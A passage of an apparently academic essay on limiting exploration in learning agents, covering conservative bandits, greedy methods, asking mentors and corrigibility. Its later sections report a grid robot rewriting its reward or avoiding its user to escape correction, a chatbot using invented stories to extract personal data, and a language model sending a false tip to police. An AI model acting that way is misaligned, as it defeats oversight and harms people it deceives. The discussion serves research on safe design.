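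Other designs leave the value of information alone and limit what the agent may do to get it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. If $\mu_0$ is the average payoff of the existing version and $\mu_{I_s}$ that of the version shown to visitor $s$, the company requires

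$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every }t,$$

with $\alpha=0.1$. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks an option by the upper confidence bound method. Before using it, the algorithm checks whether the total would stay above the limit even if every option tried so far were as bad as the evidence allows. If it might not, the algorithm uses the existing version instead.

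If message A is the existing version and message B is untested, each A the system sends adds 0.05 to its reserve, because A earns 0.5 and the limit requires only 0.45. B might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45 of the reserve. The system must therefore send A nine times before it can try B once.

The limit holds at every moment with a high probability that the designer chooses. A simpler algorithm could build up a large reserve at the start and then explore freely, but this would multiply the worst-case regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount to the regret, and Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

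The limit protects the company's total revenue, but not each visitor. Sending nine people a decent message builds up the reserve that lets the system risk a worse one on the tenth. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which the expected payoff of every choice must reach the required fraction of the existing option's payoff. This protects each person, at least on average, if the payoff measures what is good for them. The rule would also forbid B until the system could rule out the 20% response rate. The system would have to start with options close to the existing one and work outwards, as a shop might by first testing prices a few per cent from its usual price.

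Delayed effects make a reserve harder to manage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that going back to the existing policy may not rebuild the reserve immediately. For example, if a shop drives customers away with a test price, restoring the old price may not bring them back.

### Relying on variation that already exists

Raghavan and colleagues showed that a "greedy" system, which always picks the option that looks best, can learn well if the people it serves are varied enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) explains when this works for a choice between two options. Suppose a doctor has two drugs whose effects depend on the patient's age, weight and medical history. If patients vary enough, each drug will look better for some of them whatever the doctor believes, so the doctor gathers data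 on both without giving anyone the drug that looks worse. Bastani and colleagues proved that, under a precise version of this condition, the greedy method's regret grows as slowly as any other method's. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for average performance.

A designer usually can't tell in advance whether people vary enough for an algorithm to learn without exploring. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm therefore starts by giving each person the option that looks best for them, keeps checking whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they aren't. When the check fails, the people in charge can decide whether to test the neglected option at random or abandon it. That would also be a good time to ask for consent or an outside review, because until then the algorithm hasn't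 intentionally given anyone an option that looked worse.

Bastani and colleagues cite a later comparison on 524 public data sets, in which a greedy method beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. This suggests that many systems could explore much less than they do.

Greedy methods can still fail completely. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when these methods succeed in the long run. Roughly, learning the average payoff of an inferior option must be enough to reveal that it is inferior. The two messages don't meet this condition, because knowing that A has a 50% response rate doesn't reveal whether B is better. Slivkins and colleagues also found that almost any sensible algorithm succeeds when the condition holds, so a system can safely do without exploration only in easy problems.

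A program can also explore without containing any instruction to do so. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that repeatedly retrain a complicated prediction model and always choose the option it ranks highest. A random split of the data decides when each round of training stops, so the top-ranked option changes somewhat at random. With two options, this closely resembles Thompson sampling. This is convenient for engineers, and two of the paper's authors work for the marketing-software company Braze. But a person who gets an inferior message because of a random split is no better off than if the exploration had been deliberate, and a reviewer who searched the program for an exploration rule wouldn't find one.

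Existing records can replace some new experiments. Yahoo's researchers compared algorithms by replaying records of old visits, and ZipRecruiter's data from one price test were enough to work out thousands of personal prices. But records contain no results for options that nobody has tried, and they go out of date. Yahoo's records were so useful because the company had already shown randomly chosen articles to real visitors.

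### Asking people and letting them explore

An agent can also get information by asking a person directly. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that see their reward only if they accept a penalty, which represents the time of the person who answers. An agent should ask whenever the answer is worth more to it than the penalty.

For a simple choice among options, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If an answer isn't worth asking for now, it won't be worth asking for later, because the agent will know no more and will have less time to use it. The agent also shouldn't ask about situations it can't avoid. A chess program has nothing to gain by learning how good the opening position is, since every game starts there.

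A designer could penalize an agent for experiments in the same way. In the example of the two messages, trying B once loses 0.05 responses and gains 0.04 for each later person. With an added penalty of 10 responses per trial, a single trial would be worthwhile only if more than about 250 people were still to come. The penalty could reflect the harm to the person involved, which the agent would otherwise ignore, but it wouldn't stop a service with millions of users from experimenting.

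An agent that looks only one question ahead may conclude that asking is useless, because a single answer rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues warn that such an agent stops asking too early.

Asking matters most before an irreversible action. An agent that has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout. In 2025, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues studied agents that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They proved that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn, and lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, the agent can ask less often over time and still do almost as well as the mentor.

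Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) goes further and leaves most of the exploring to the mentor. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible theories predicts. Suppose the agent in the message example must consider enough theories to cover 95% of its probability. At first, these include the theory that 20% of people respond to B, so it sends A. If the mentor then sends B to three people and all of them respond, the probability of the 20% theory falls to 2.3%, so the agent can ignore that theory and switch to B. With only two responses, it would still send A.

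Cohen and Hutter proved that if an agent is sufficiently pessimistic and its set of theories meets certain conditions, it will, with high probability, never cause certain kinds of event that have not happened before. Its performance eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's, and it hands over control to the mentor less and less often. However, it discovers little that the mentor wouldn't have tried. The mentor's experiments can also harm people, but a person decides to run them, and consent and review rules can apply to that person.

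### The harm from learning too little

Limiting experiments can protect people from harm, but it can also leave existing mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a day with a method that works for half of them, and an untested method would work for 70%. If the clinic never tests the new method, 200 fewer patients recover each day than could have. If the new method would instead work for only 20%, testing it on 100 patients would mean 30 fewer recoveries. Without a test, the patients who would have recovered with a better method never find out, so they don't complain.

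This argument holds only when the agent's payoff matches what is good for people. The two match in the clinic, but a pricing program's discoveries may make customers worse off, as ZipRecruiter's did. The public therefore loses less from strict limits in pricing and advertising than in medicine.

Short horizons have another disadvantage. An agent that ignores next year has less reason to run experiments that would help it with later customers, but also less reason to keep the present customer's goodwill. ZipRecruiter's managers limited their personalized prices because they were thinking about the long term, which a program that counted only the current sale would have had no reason to do.

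Asking can also become a burden. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a person on call to answer questions is costly in itself, and an agent may act too quickly for anyone to reply in time. A person who must approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. In the example of the robot and the off switch, deferring to an owner who is wrong 20% of the time was worth 4 points instead of 6. If frequent questions make the owner careless, each additional question makes all the answers less valuable.

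Making information less valuable can also remove a robot's reason to defer. In that example, the robot gained 4 points by waiting for its owner's decision, entirely because of what it learned from it. If its designer subtracted more than 4 points for information about the owner's wishes, the robot would act without waiting.

An agent can accept correction without being curious. Everitt and colleagues compare several agent designs using the example of a robot on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the program. The robot can also change its own program by stepping on certain squares.

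| Design | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Changes its program to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Follows its current goal and plans for the effects of a change in that goal | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Follows its current goal and ignores the effects of a change in that goal | Neither avoids the user nor changes the program, and collects diamonds after the correction |
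| Tries to learn what the user really wants | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The robot that ignores future changes to its goal accepts correction but places no value on information about the user's wishes, so it has one less reason to probe the user. But it also wouldn't make a detour to be corrected, so if the user weren't on its path, it would go on collecting rocks. The robot that tries to learn what the user wants would find out about the mistake, which is a strong argument for keeping some incentive to learn.

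### Limiting the means of learning

Everitt and colleagues also describe a danger with a robot that tries to learn what its user wants. Under their assumptions, it has no reason to push the user towards a convenient answer, because that would make the answer less informative. But it might "forcefully" interrogate the user to find out more. Making an agent's learning uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, doesn't prevent this either.

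Path-specific objectives are one way to limit how an agent learns what people want without removing its reason to learn it. A designer could count toward the agent's payoff what it learns from records, ordinary events and questions that people know they may refuse, but exclude what it learns by provoking people. The agent would still value knowing what someone wants and have a reason to wait for an answer, but it would gain nothing by altering a display to see what the user chose.

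The hard part is separating asking from provoking. The reciprocal chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' study only talked to people and asked questions, but it used invented stories and sympathy to get personal information. A rule that allowed all questions would have allowed this. A better rule would also require the agent to be truthful about why it is asking, but this requirement is harder to write into a payoff or to check.

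Banning one method makes the alternatives more valuable, just as hiding an applicant's school made the applicant's race more useful to know. A list of permitted methods is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones, and it works better if the agent also has less to gain from the information. For example, an agent looking for a good enough price has less reason to search for a loophole than one looking for the best price.

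Most of the guarantees in this section depend on a designer being able to write down the agent's payoff or the rule by which it chooses. Developers of language models mostly have to rely on training, instructions and technical restrictions. Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions, for example, didn't mention filling in forms, so it could send its false tip to the Philadelphia police without breaking them. Software that only let the model read web pages would have stopped the tip, whatever the model's reason for sending it.
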